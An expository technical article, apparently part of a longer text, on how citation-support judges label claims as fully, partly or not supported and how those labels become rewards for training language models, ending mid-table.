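# Using citation-support scores as a training reward: turning full, partial and no support into numbers

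## Cited answers and training by reward

Citation-support training teaches a language model to write answers that its cited sources support. The model answers a question from a set of documents and cites a document for each claim. A second model, the attribution judge, compares each claim (usually a sentence, sometimes a single fact within one) with its cited source and labels the support as full, partial or none. A program converts these labels into numbers, most often 1, 0.5 and 0, and combines them into a score for the answer, which is the reward. Training adjusts the first model, called the policy, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

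### Why retrieved passages are not enough

The documents usually come from a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages that look relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. RAG doesn't force the model to use only these passages, and the model can also draw on the large amount of general knowledge it gained in training. Researchers call this knowledge parametric memory because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters.

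Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a realistic question-answering system and sorted its mistakes into sixteen types. Some happen before the model writes anything, when the search misses the relevant passage or a filtering step ranks it too low to pass on. Others happen after the model has received the passages. Asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the model answered that the company had raised no funds, but the passages covered 2018 without mentioning fundraising. Asked for a patient's past medical history, it gave Parkinson's disease, which the passages did not mention. Asked for a company's liabilities, it calculated an answer from general financial knowledge when it should have declined to answer.

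Better search would prevent only some wrong answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated questions by whether their passages contained enough information to answer them. When the passages did not, the large models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and they still made errors when the passages did.

Subtle errors may be more common than invented facts. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. Twelve of 40 responses contained at least one unsupported statement, and most of these statements did not involve made-up names or numbers. For example, a model stated a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok, or described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in the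 text indicated this. Forty responses and one annotator are not enough to establish a rate, but the pattern recurs elsewhere. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined answers based on videos and found more unsupported claims where the wording moved further from the source. This is a correlation, so the looser wording may not cause the errors.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. For the frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims were judged to be supported by the cited page. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact support rates are uncertain because the scoring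 program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

### What a citation gives the reader

A reader can usually check in a minute whether a cited page supports a claim, while establishing whether the claim is true can take expertise and several hours. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made this argument about the people who rate answers during training, who agree with one another more when they judge support than when they judge accuracy unaided. The argument also applies to anyone who reads the answer later. A short verbatim quotation makes the check quicker, which is why Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had their model quote its evidence instead of linking to whole pages.

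The benefit depends on someone checking the sources. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so a reader who never opens the source may trust the answer more than it deserves. The figures from Onweller and colleagues suggest that a quick glance at the source offers little protection, because the link can work and the page can be on topic without containing the claim.

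### Four properties of a cited claim

It is easy to run together several things that one might want from a cited claim:

- *Support*: the cited source backs the claim.
- *Truth*: the claim is correct.
- *Relevance*: the claim helps to answer the question.
- *Derivation*: the model got the claim from the source, and did not write it from memory and find a source afterwards.

A claim can have any one of the first three without the others. Derivation concerns how the text was produced, so even a perfect reading of the finished answer may not reveal it.

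*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes factuality, which is whether a claim is true, from attribution, which is whether the cited evidence entails it. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite, the model they trained to quote its evidence, could give answers that were supported but false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible, while a separate rating found only 22.4% of the same answers truthful. This is partly because hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so there is a page to quote for the false answer but not for the true one. Conversely, Joren and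 colleagues found that models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient to establish the answer.

Relevance fails more comically. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, with a quotation to match. The support is perfect and the question remains unanswered. (Onweller and colleagues use "relevant" for something else, namely whether the *source* is on the same topic as the claim.)

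Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page containing that sentence. It may have read the fact there, or it may have produced the fact from memory and then attached a page that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The printed answer is the same in both cases. The difference matters little to a reader who only wants backing for this one claim, but it could matter a lot to a reader who relies on the system to work from the documents, say because the law changed last month. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a citation will give the old rule when its memory and the page disagree.

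Experimenters test whether an answer derives from the passage it cites by changing the passages and running the model again. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a model's own answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited, and left the originally cited passage in place. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the edit it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for about one claim in seven. The rate was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. Without the planted words the rate is zero by construction. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% in a similar test, but they did not subtract such a baseline. Khan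 and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to use the passages.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a different edit. They replaced a fact throughout the passages with a false one and asked again, so a model that repeated the original fact must have taken it from memory. Across six open models of up to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, and the four larger models cited those claims nearly as readily as claims that followed the passages. Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Abbas and colleagues consider this inherent to the problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and passage usually match,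 but it fits their experiment poorly. The edit had removed the original fact from every passage, so the cited text contradicted the claim, and the checkers missed a contradiction that a competent support judge should have caught.

A support reward measures only whether a piece of text supports a claim. It doesn't measure whether the text is right or where the claim came from, and it can't account for relevance unless the judge is given the question. A policy can therefore earn the full reward for a false claim taken from an inaccurate page, or for a sentence copied from a good page that doesn't answer the question. Training should not be expected to produce these missing properties as a by-product. Khan and Bhuyan compared three search agents, trained with rewards for correct final answers, with the model all three started from. None followed the planted words detectably less often than that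 model, and one followed them slightly more often on one dataset. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, though it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

### How a score changes a model

The simplest use of a reward is rejection sampling. The policy writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) teaches the policy to reproduce the best ones. The term can be confusing because Nakano and colleagues use it for picking the best of several answers when responding to a question, with no further training.

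Keeping only the winners throws away what the losers could teach. Preference pairs use both. From two answers to the same question, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer, and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises its probability relative to the other. DPO measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model. If *d* is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under that copy, training reduces

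−log σ(β(*d* of the preferred answer − *d* of the other)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the policy back. Once someone has built the pairs, the size of the score gap no longer matters in this basic form. Only the ordering does.

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes, and each answer's reward is used to raise or lower that answer's probability. A raw reward is a poor guide to which, because 0.7 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. The algorithms therefore use an *advantage*, which is how far a reward lies above or below the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional model to predict this expected reward. It also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any word, so that a batch with high rewards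 by chance does not change the policy too much.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the extra model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.141, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the best answer, discourages the worst and has no effect on the middle two. Rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. If the gap of 0.02 is only noise in the judge, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it would from a real difference. When all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy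 learns nothing from the group.

Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards odd text that scores well. The usual way to limit this is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) subtract β log(*p*/*p*₀) from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), where *p* is the token's probability under the policy and *p*₀ its probability under the initial model. With β at 0.1, a rise in a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the reward by about 0.07. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the initial model but leaves it less room to improve.

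### From human raters to automatic judges

The first large systems of this kind rewarded answers that people preferred. WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021 on its GPT-3 model, searched the web, collected quotations and wrote an answer with references. People made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of such answers, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer overall. Nakano and colleagues trained the policy against that prediction with PPO and a KL penalty, but picking the best of 64 answers worked better. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the plain imitation-trained model 68% of the time, against 58% for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022 and explicitly added support to the ratings. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the better of two. The reward model learned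 from 33,242 rated pairs and also predicted preference, with the joint judgement "supported and plausible" as a side task. The policy was trained with an older algorithm, advantage actor-critic, plus a KL penalty. Some later summaries, including *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), describe GopherCite's reward as a yes-or-no prediction of support, but this does not match the original paper.

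Human ratings on that scale could not cover every sentence of every answer that a policy writes during training. Huang and colleagues instead used an entailment model, a program that decides whether one text follows from another. A sentence earned +0.2 if its cited passages entailed it and −0.2 if they did not, with separate rewards for useful citations and for correct answers. In the plainest version of their rejection sampling, the program scored 16 answers to each of roughly 3,000 questions, or about 48,000 answers, sentence by sentence, while all of WebGPT's comparisons covered at most 43,000 answers. Researchers have since used general-purpose language models in the same role, some of them very cheaply. Of the eight judges that Leung, Lumer and colleagues priced in June 2026, the most expensive cost about fifty times as much per decision as the cheapest. The judge in such a set-up is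 the reward model, so the policy also learns from the judge's systematic errors.

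## How a judge assigns a support label

Suppose someone asks a model about the Ellery Bridge, an invented example, and the model answers in four sentences. Source A is a town history that gives the bridge's length as 410 metres and its opening year as 1932. Source B is a ferry timetable.

| | Sentence | Cites | Support label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Ellery Bridge opened in 1932. | A | Full |
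| 2 | It is 410 metres long and carries 20,000 vehicles a day. | A | Partial |
| 3 | Engineers replaced its cables in 1998. | B | None |
| 4 | The city banned lorries from it in 2015. | nothing | None |

A program produces these labels in four steps. It splits the answer into claims, finds the text that each claim cites, gives each claim and its cited text to the judge, and records the judge's label. Each step involves decisions that can change a label even when the answer and its sources stay the same.

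### Splitting the answer and pairing claims with sources

The simplest unit to judge is the sentence. TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations for search systems, used it in its 2024 and 2025 tracks on retrieval-augmented generation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) explains that each team had to submit its answers already divided into sentences, with a list of citations for each sentence.

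Other designs let the model that writes the answer divide it up, so the model decides how much text each label covers. In *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the model marked the beginning and end of each statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write research reports and had it wrap each cited claim in a tag. A program then treated any text outside the tags as uncited claims.

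Pairing citations with claims is hard because a citation mark doesn't show how much of the preceding text it covers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions about clinical guidelines and applied each citation only to the nearest claim before it. Onweller and colleagues' program instead applied each citation to every uncited sentence before it.

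The judge may also need more than the sentence and its cited source. Sentence 2 begins with "It", and a judge that sees only this sentence and source A has to assume that "It" is the bridge. The TREC judge received only the sentence and the source. Zhang, Bai and colleagues added the user's question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did too, but warned the judge to treat the question as context and never as evidence. Without that warning, a judge might label a claim as supported because it repeats a detail found only in the user's question.

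### Entailment models and prompted language models

Huang and colleagues used an entailment model as their judge. *ALiiCE* (2024), a method for scoring citations, also uses one, an 11-billion-parameter model called TRUE that outputs yes or no. The label applies to the whole claim, so sentence 2 gets the same "no" as sentence 3, even though source A confirms half of sentence 2 and the ferry timetable has nothing to do with cables.

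Many entailment models can also give a probability, which estimates how likely it is that the whole claim follows from the source. A probability of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the claim follows. Source A clearly doesn't establish the traffic figure, so a good entailment model should give sentence 2 a probability near zero.

A general-purpose language model can apply a written definition, so a judge's designers can ask it for one of three labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues replaced an earlier benchmark's entailment model with GPT-4o, partly because they thought the smaller model might overlook partial support. TREC 2024 also used GPT-4o as the judge. The prompt suggested checking whether the statement would be accurate if it began with "according to the citation", and required a reply containing only the label.

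Prompts also differ in when the judge gives its reasoning. LongCite's prompt puts the label before the analysis, so the analysis can't affect the label unless the model has already reasoned beforehand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had their judge reason first, then copy out the words that supported the claim, and then give a verdict. They took the majority of three verdicts. If the judge could not decide between labels, it was instructed to choose the one indicating less support.

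### How much support makes it partial?

In the TREC tracks, a passage partially supports a sentence if it backs some but not all of the information in the sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept this definition for the second year. The definition sets no minimum amount, whereas LongCite's prompt requires the source to support "more than half of the content" for partial support, and allows the small remainder to be missing from the source or even contradict it.

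A longer sentence that also cites source A might read, "The Ellery Bridge is 410 metres long, has four lanes, cost two million pounds, is painted green and sways in high winds." The source confirms one of these five facts. This is partial support under the TREC definition but no support under LongCite's, because most of the key points are absent from the source.

LongCite's prompt is not entirely consistent. It defines partial support as more than half of the statement being supported, but its example of partial support is a statement with two key points, only one of which the source supports. Sentence 2 of the bridge answer is such a case, so it counts as partial under the example. Zhu and colleagues reused LongCite's wording in their training reward but dropped the example, so their judge has to decide whether exactly half is enough. The definition of full support is also odd. It requires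 only that the source support "most information" in the statement, but restricts the label to statements nearly identical to parts of the source. Read literally, it would exclude an accurate paraphrase and might admit a near-copy with one small unsupported detail.

These differences matter because partial support can be common. In the clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, it made up nearly all of the failures. Their counts for the 14 models add up to 7,049 claims with at least one genuine quotation from the guidelines. The judge found 3,902 fully supported, 3,027 partially supported, 118 unsupported and two contradicted by the quotation. It used a definition like TREC's, under which one supported point is enough for the partial label. A rule like LongCite's would move some of the 3,027 claims down to no support, though the published counts don't show how many. The guidelines also contained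 an answer to every question, so a system that has to find its own sources would presumably produce more unsupported claims.

"Partial" also covers different kinds of error. A claim can add something that the source doesn't mention. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended discussing low-dose aspirin and gave no starting week. A claim can also exaggerate what the source contains. *SemanticCite* (2025), a system for checking citations in research papers, gives an example of partial support in which a sentence states that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of heart disease, but the source reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies. Under the prompt in *InsightRAG* (2026), a claim that overstates the paper it cites is also partially supported.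 Such a claim doesn't clearly fit the TREC definition, because no separate part of the sentence could be called supported.

### Contradicted claims and unmentioned claims

Three labels based on the degree of support don't show whether a source is silent on a claim or disagrees with it. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, proposed three different labels in a framework called AttrScore:

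- *Attributable*: the source fully supports the answer.
- *Extrapolatory*: the source lacks the information needed to check the answer.
- *Contradictory*: the answer conflicts with the source.

In one example from Yue and colleagues, the search engine New Bing gave Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 as 4.31% but cited a page that listed it as 3.81%, so the label is contradictory. New Bing also gave a petrol price for California but cited an article in which the relevant passage reported only the national average, so the label is extrapolatory. The labels match the standard outputs of an entailment model (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so Yue and colleagues could train judges on existing entailment data.

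AttrScore identifies the kind of error, which could help a developer fix it, but not the degree of support. It labels both sentences 2 and 3 of the bridge answer extrapolatory, although one is half supported by its source and the other cites a ferry timetable.

Later schemes are designed to record both how much a source supports a claim and whether it contradicts the claim. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, use four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. A claim that is partly supported and partly contradicted could fit two of these labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who also use four labels, count the whole claim as contradicted if the source contradicts any point in it, whatever else the source supports. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of sources for machine-written summaries, annotators choose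 full, partial or no support and then answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether the source refutes the statement.

The table applies these definitions to the sentence with five facts and to a second sentence, "The Ellery Bridge is 410 metres long, has four lanes and opened in 1932". The second sentence cites a source that confirms the length and the number of lanes but gives the opening year as 1934.

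| Scheme | One fact of five supported, four unmentioned | Two facts of three supported, one contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024 and TREC 2025 | Partial | Partial |
| LongCite and DeepRubric | None | Partial |
| AttrScore | Extrapolatory | Contradictory |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Partial | Contradicted |
| *Where did you get that?* | Partial, not refuted | Partial, refuted |

LongCite's wording gives a better label to a sentence with an error that the cited source contradicts than to a sentence with one supported fact and four that the source doesn't mention. This ranking is hard to defend if the label is meant to protect the reader, since the unmentioned facts may well be true. It makes more sense if the label measures how much of the sentence came from the source.

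The TREC definitions reserve "no support" for completely irrelevant passages, so an on-topic passage that contradicts a one-fact sentence fits none of the three labels. The prompt for GPT-4o avoids this problem by requiring only that the citation not support any part of the statement.

### Splitting sentences into single facts

Much of the trouble with "partial" comes from sentences that make several claims at once. If the program first divides sentence 2 into "The bridge is 410 metres long" and "The bridge carries 20,000 vehicles a day", source A fully supports the first claim and doesn't support the second, so neither needs a partial label. The sentence with five facts gets one label of full support and four of no support, so TREC's judge and LongCite's no longer label it differently.

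*ALiiCE* does this by grammar. It builds a tree of how the words in a sentence depend on one another, then uses the positions of the citation marks to extract the claim belonging to each. From "Cups can be made of glass [1] or plastic [2][3]" it extracts one claim about glass and one about plastic, and checks each against its own sources. Judging the whole sentence at once can mislead because the entailment model gets all three passages together, which may be more text than it handles well. Also, where the evidence for two claims overlaps, the check for redundant citations can reject a correct citation. Errors in extraction seem to affect few verdicts, since cleaning up the extracted claims changed the verdict for only 5 of 1,935 claims on one set of questions and 32 of 3,923 on another. But the method splits a sentence only if its citations are in different places. If they are all at the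 end, as in sentence 2, the sentence remains one claim and gets a single yes or no.

A language model can split any sentence, wherever the citations are. Splitting would not remove every partial label, because some claims, such as "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction", are already single facts. The clinical data give some idea of how many would remain. Of the 3,145 claims that the judge marked partial or unsupported, it attributed 2,725 to additions that the quotation didn't mention, and splitting should separate most of these into facts with full support and facts with none. The other 420 exaggerated a point in the quotation, usually by turning a cautious recommendation into a firm one.

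A judge that checks claims one by one can give different labels depending on whether it takes the claims from the answer or from the reference. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared answers with a reference answer and used "partially supported" for answers that left something out. Many of these incomplete answers made only correct claims. When GPT-4.1 listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, it labelled only 16% of the incomplete answers as partial on one dataset. When it listed the claims in the reference instead, it caught 87%. A cited claim, however, doesn't have to include everything in its source. Sentence 1 has full support even though it leaves out the length of the bridge, which source A gives, and a prompt borrowed from the grading of complete answers could wrongly mark it down. Zhang also tested answers that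 repeated popular misconceptions, which is closer to the problem of support. On those, listing the answer's own claims worked at least as well as judging the answer whole for all four judges tested.

### Claims without citations

TREC's rule for uncited sentences is the bluntest, since it automatically counts them as having no support. That suits sentence 4, which states a fact a reader might want to check, but it's harsher on a sentence such as "The bridge has had an eventful history", which only introduces the others.

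Zhang, Bai and colleagues ask the judge whether each uncited statement needs a citation at all. Introductions, transitions, summaries and inferences from earlier parts of the answer do not need one, and the program treats them as fully supported. Any other uncited statement counts as unsupported. Zhu and colleagues do the same and tell the judge what to look for, including numbers, comparisons and empirical results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead filter out sentences that make no checkable claim before they count anything. Depending on the scheme, an introductory sentence can lower an answer's score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

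The exemption for inferences is the riskiest part of LongCite's rule. The judge that decides whether a statement needs a citation sees the question and the answer but not the source. If the bridge answer ended with "The bridge is therefore the busiest in the region", the judge could accept this as an inference from the traffic figure. The program would then count it as fully supported, although source A contains neither the traffic figure nor this claim.

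### Several sources, and how much of each

Some claims need more than one source. Showing that the Ellery Bridge was the longest in the country when it opened, for example, requires its length and opening year from one source and a list of older bridges from another. Hu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which sources combine: they may contribute independent facts, contribute facts about something they have in common, or form a chain in which one fact leads to the next. A judge that sees the sources one at a time can find at most partial support for such a claim, even if the model has cited everything the claim needs.

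LongCite, DeepRubric and ALiiCE all join the cited texts before judging support. The TREC tracks allowed many citations per sentence (up to 20 in 2024) but judged only the first, because human assessors also had to read the passages and the organizers preferred to spend the budget on covering more questions. Thakur and colleagues also had the informal impression that GPT-4o judged better with one passage at a time. Joining the texts is a fairer test of the claim, but it gives the judge more to read and so more chances to miss something.

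The size of each cited passage affects the label in much the same way. TREC's passages were usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. LongCite mainly uses numbered sentences because fixed 128-token blocks often cut a sentence in half. *InsightRAG* gives the judge the full text of the cited paper, and the judge must find the strongest passage and its page.

A short citation is easier to check, but it may leave out words that the claim depends on. In the clinical test, the quotations that Claude Opus 5 chose fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then had the judge look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections given to the model, and the share rose to 85.1%. So about half of the claims were fully supported by those sections but not by the quotations.

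Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided the same documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences, asked four models to cite the blocks, and compared only claims that cited similar amounts of text in total. Citation quality, which combines citation recall and citation precision, was usually best with blocks of four to eight sentences. For claims citing four to seven sentences in all, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 with single-sentence blocks and 0.69 with blocks of four. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and choosing the best size after seeing the results slightly exaggerates its advantage, but single sentences were not best in any of the 16 comparisons across models and amounts of text. Wang and colleagues suggest that sentences depend on their neighbours. For example, if one sentence names a person and the next says "he", neither supports the claim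 alone. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because citation precision is assessed for each block separately, and a single sentence is less likely than a paragraph to contain a key point of the claim.

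## From labels to one reward for the whole answer

The usual conversion gives a claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Evaluators of finished systems use these numbers too. In the TREC tracks, Upadhyay and colleagues combine them into two scores. Weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences in the answer, and weighted precision is the same total divided by the number of citations judged. The bridge answer had one sentence with full support, one with partial support, one that cited a ferry timetable and one that cited nothing, so

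weighted recall = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375

weighted precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

Precision is higher than recall because it doesn't count the uncited sentence. For the same reason, precision would be a poor reward by itself. If the model removed the ferry timetable citation from sentence 3 and changed nothing else, precision would rise to 0.75. Recall would stay at 0.375, since the sentence has no support with or without the citation.

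Zhang, Bai and colleagues calculate recall in the same way for LongCite, except that introductions and other sentences that need no citation count as 1. The bridge answer has no such sentences, so its recall is again 0.375. Their precision has no half marks. A citation earns 1 if it supports at least some key point of the statement and 0 otherwise, so source A earns 1 both times, the timetable earns 0, and precision is 0.67. They then combine precision *P* and recall *R* for the whole answer with the harmonic mean,

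F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is 0.48 here. The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever the two numbers differ, and it is zero if either of them is zero.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used scores of this kind as part of the reward for training an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long cited reports. Its judge also gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for support, but the program calculates F1 for each claim separately and then averages the results. Zhu and colleagues adapted this reward for DeepRubric, whose published formulas are detailed enough to show how much a support label affects the reward.

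### The DeepRubric reward

DeepRubric's judge, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gives each cited claim a recall score for support and a precision score for whether its sources contain any key information from the claim. For an uncited claim, precision is automatically 1 and recall depends on whether the claim needed a citation.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Claim score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
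| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, only a small part supported | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, but needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula divides zero by zero when a source is irrelevant. Shao and colleagues set the score to 0 in this case, while Zhu and colleagues don't mention the case.

Partial support therefore scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. This makes the partial-credit value λ two thirds, even though the judge gives partial support a mark of 0.5.

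The precision score has little other effect. A source that supports more than half of a claim must contain some of the claim's key information, so a consistent judge will give a precision of 1 whenever recall is above zero. When recall is zero, the claim score is zero whatever the precision. The judge also reads all the sources for a claim together, so an irrelevant source next to a good one need not lower the score. LongCite scores each citation separately, so its precision would fall in that case.

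The bridge answer has claim scores of 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, which average 0.417. This average makes up 60% of DeepRubric's citation reward. The other 40% is a format score that depends on how the citations look:

format score = *v* × *m* × (0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*).

Here *v* is the share of cited source IDs that match something the model retrieved, and *m* is the share of cited claims with at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters. *d* measures how the citations are spread through the report, and *n* is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

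In the bridge answer, both sources are real and the cited sentences are long enough, so *v* and *m* are 1. With two sources out of six, the format score is between 0.77 and 0.87, depending on the spread. The citation reward is then between 0.56 and 0.60. Support contributes only 0.25 of that, so more than half of the reward is for form, even though only one of the answer's four sentences is fully supported.

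The citation reward is itself only a fifth of the total:

total reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search.

The rubric is a list of about seven criteria written for each question, such as a fact the report should state or a comparison it should make. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The format term checks the structure of the output, and the search term rises with the number of searches and page visits, up to six.

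Support thus has a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The form of the citations also has a weight of 0.12, with 0.08 from the citation reward and 0.04 from the format term, a fifth of which depends on whether the report contains any citations. The next table shows how much some small improvements would add to the reward, assuming valid citations and equally weighted criteria.

| Change to a report | Added reward |
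|---|---|
| One claim in ten goes from partial to full support | 0.004 |
| One claim in ten goes from no support to full support | 0.012 |
| One more valid source, up to six | 0.003 |
| One more search or page visit, up to six | 0.017 |
| One of seven criteria rises by one grade | 0.018 |

Raising one criterion from 2 to 3 adds more than four times as much reward as fixing a partially supported claim. Citing one more source adds about two thirds as much as fixing the claim, before counting any effect on the spread of citations.

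A difference of 0.004 can still matter, especially when reports otherwise score about the same, because GRPO compares each report with others on the same question. Zhu and colleagues sample eight reports at a time. If their rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rubric alone gives the total reward a standard deviation of 0.05, and an extra 0.004 changes a report's advantage by only about 0.08. If the eight reports tie on everything else, the 0.004 determines which of them training reinforces.

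Adding the terms together also means that good citations can partly make up for poor content. A DeepRubric report that meets none of its criteria can still collect up to 0.2 for its citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains search agents on questions with known answers, avoids this by multiplying:

reward = (1 − α) × correct + α × correct × evidence.

"Correct" is 1 or 0, "evidence" is a normalised score from a rubric that takes citations into account, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets no reward, however good its citations are, and a correct answer gets a reward of at least 1 − α. Citations can therefore only change the ranking among correct answers. This is safer, but it doesn't work for an open-ended research report, which has no single correct answer to check.

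### Did the citation reward help?

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 200 examples and then trained it with GRPO for 140 steps. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on three research benchmarks from 60.8 to 68.3. On ScholarQA-CS2, the one that measures citations, citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers on this benchmark and a different model judged them during training, so the improvement was not confined to the training judge. Recall had already reached 72.1 by step 75.

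None of their experiments shows how much of this came from the citation reward. They compared several ways of writing the rubrics but kept the weights of the reward terms the same. The rubric could also have improved the citations, since many of its criteria ask for facts found in retrieved documents.

People also compared 30 pairs of reports from DeepRubric and DR Tulu without knowing which model wrote which. On citation quality, DeepRubric won 11 comparisons, tied 12 and lost 7. The margin is small, and the comparison doesn't measure the value of a citation reward because both models had trained with one.

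Shao and colleagues came closer to testing it. They trained DR Tulu with the citation reward for 650 steps, then continued training two copies to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without it. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, and the copy without it averaged 61.2. On ScholarQA-CS2, they scored 86.4 and 86.7. The extra 650 steps of citation reward evidently didn't raise these scores, but both copies had already learned from the reward, so we can't tell from this experiment what the first 650 steps contributed.

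In their main run, Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving performance and the calls to the judge slowed training. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. DR Tulu's citation recall on ScholarQA-CS2 was 51.6 before reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues report 76.1 at step 1,000 and 73.7 at step 1,900, and Shao and colleagues report 71.6 for the final model.

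My reading would be too confident if it treated this decline as proof that citation skills fade without the reward.

The final figure is the lowest of the three, even though the reward had been back on for 650 steps. The length of the reports also changed during the run. Training one copy without the citation reward from the start would be a better test, but neither paper reports such a run.

### Changing the numbers without changing the training

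If the reward is just the average of the claim scores, replacing 1, 0.5 and 0 with 1, 0 and −1 makes no difference under GRPO, even though unsupported claims now count against the answer. Each new score is twice the old score minus one, so the answer's average is also twice the old average minus one. To calculate advantages, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of two.

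| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
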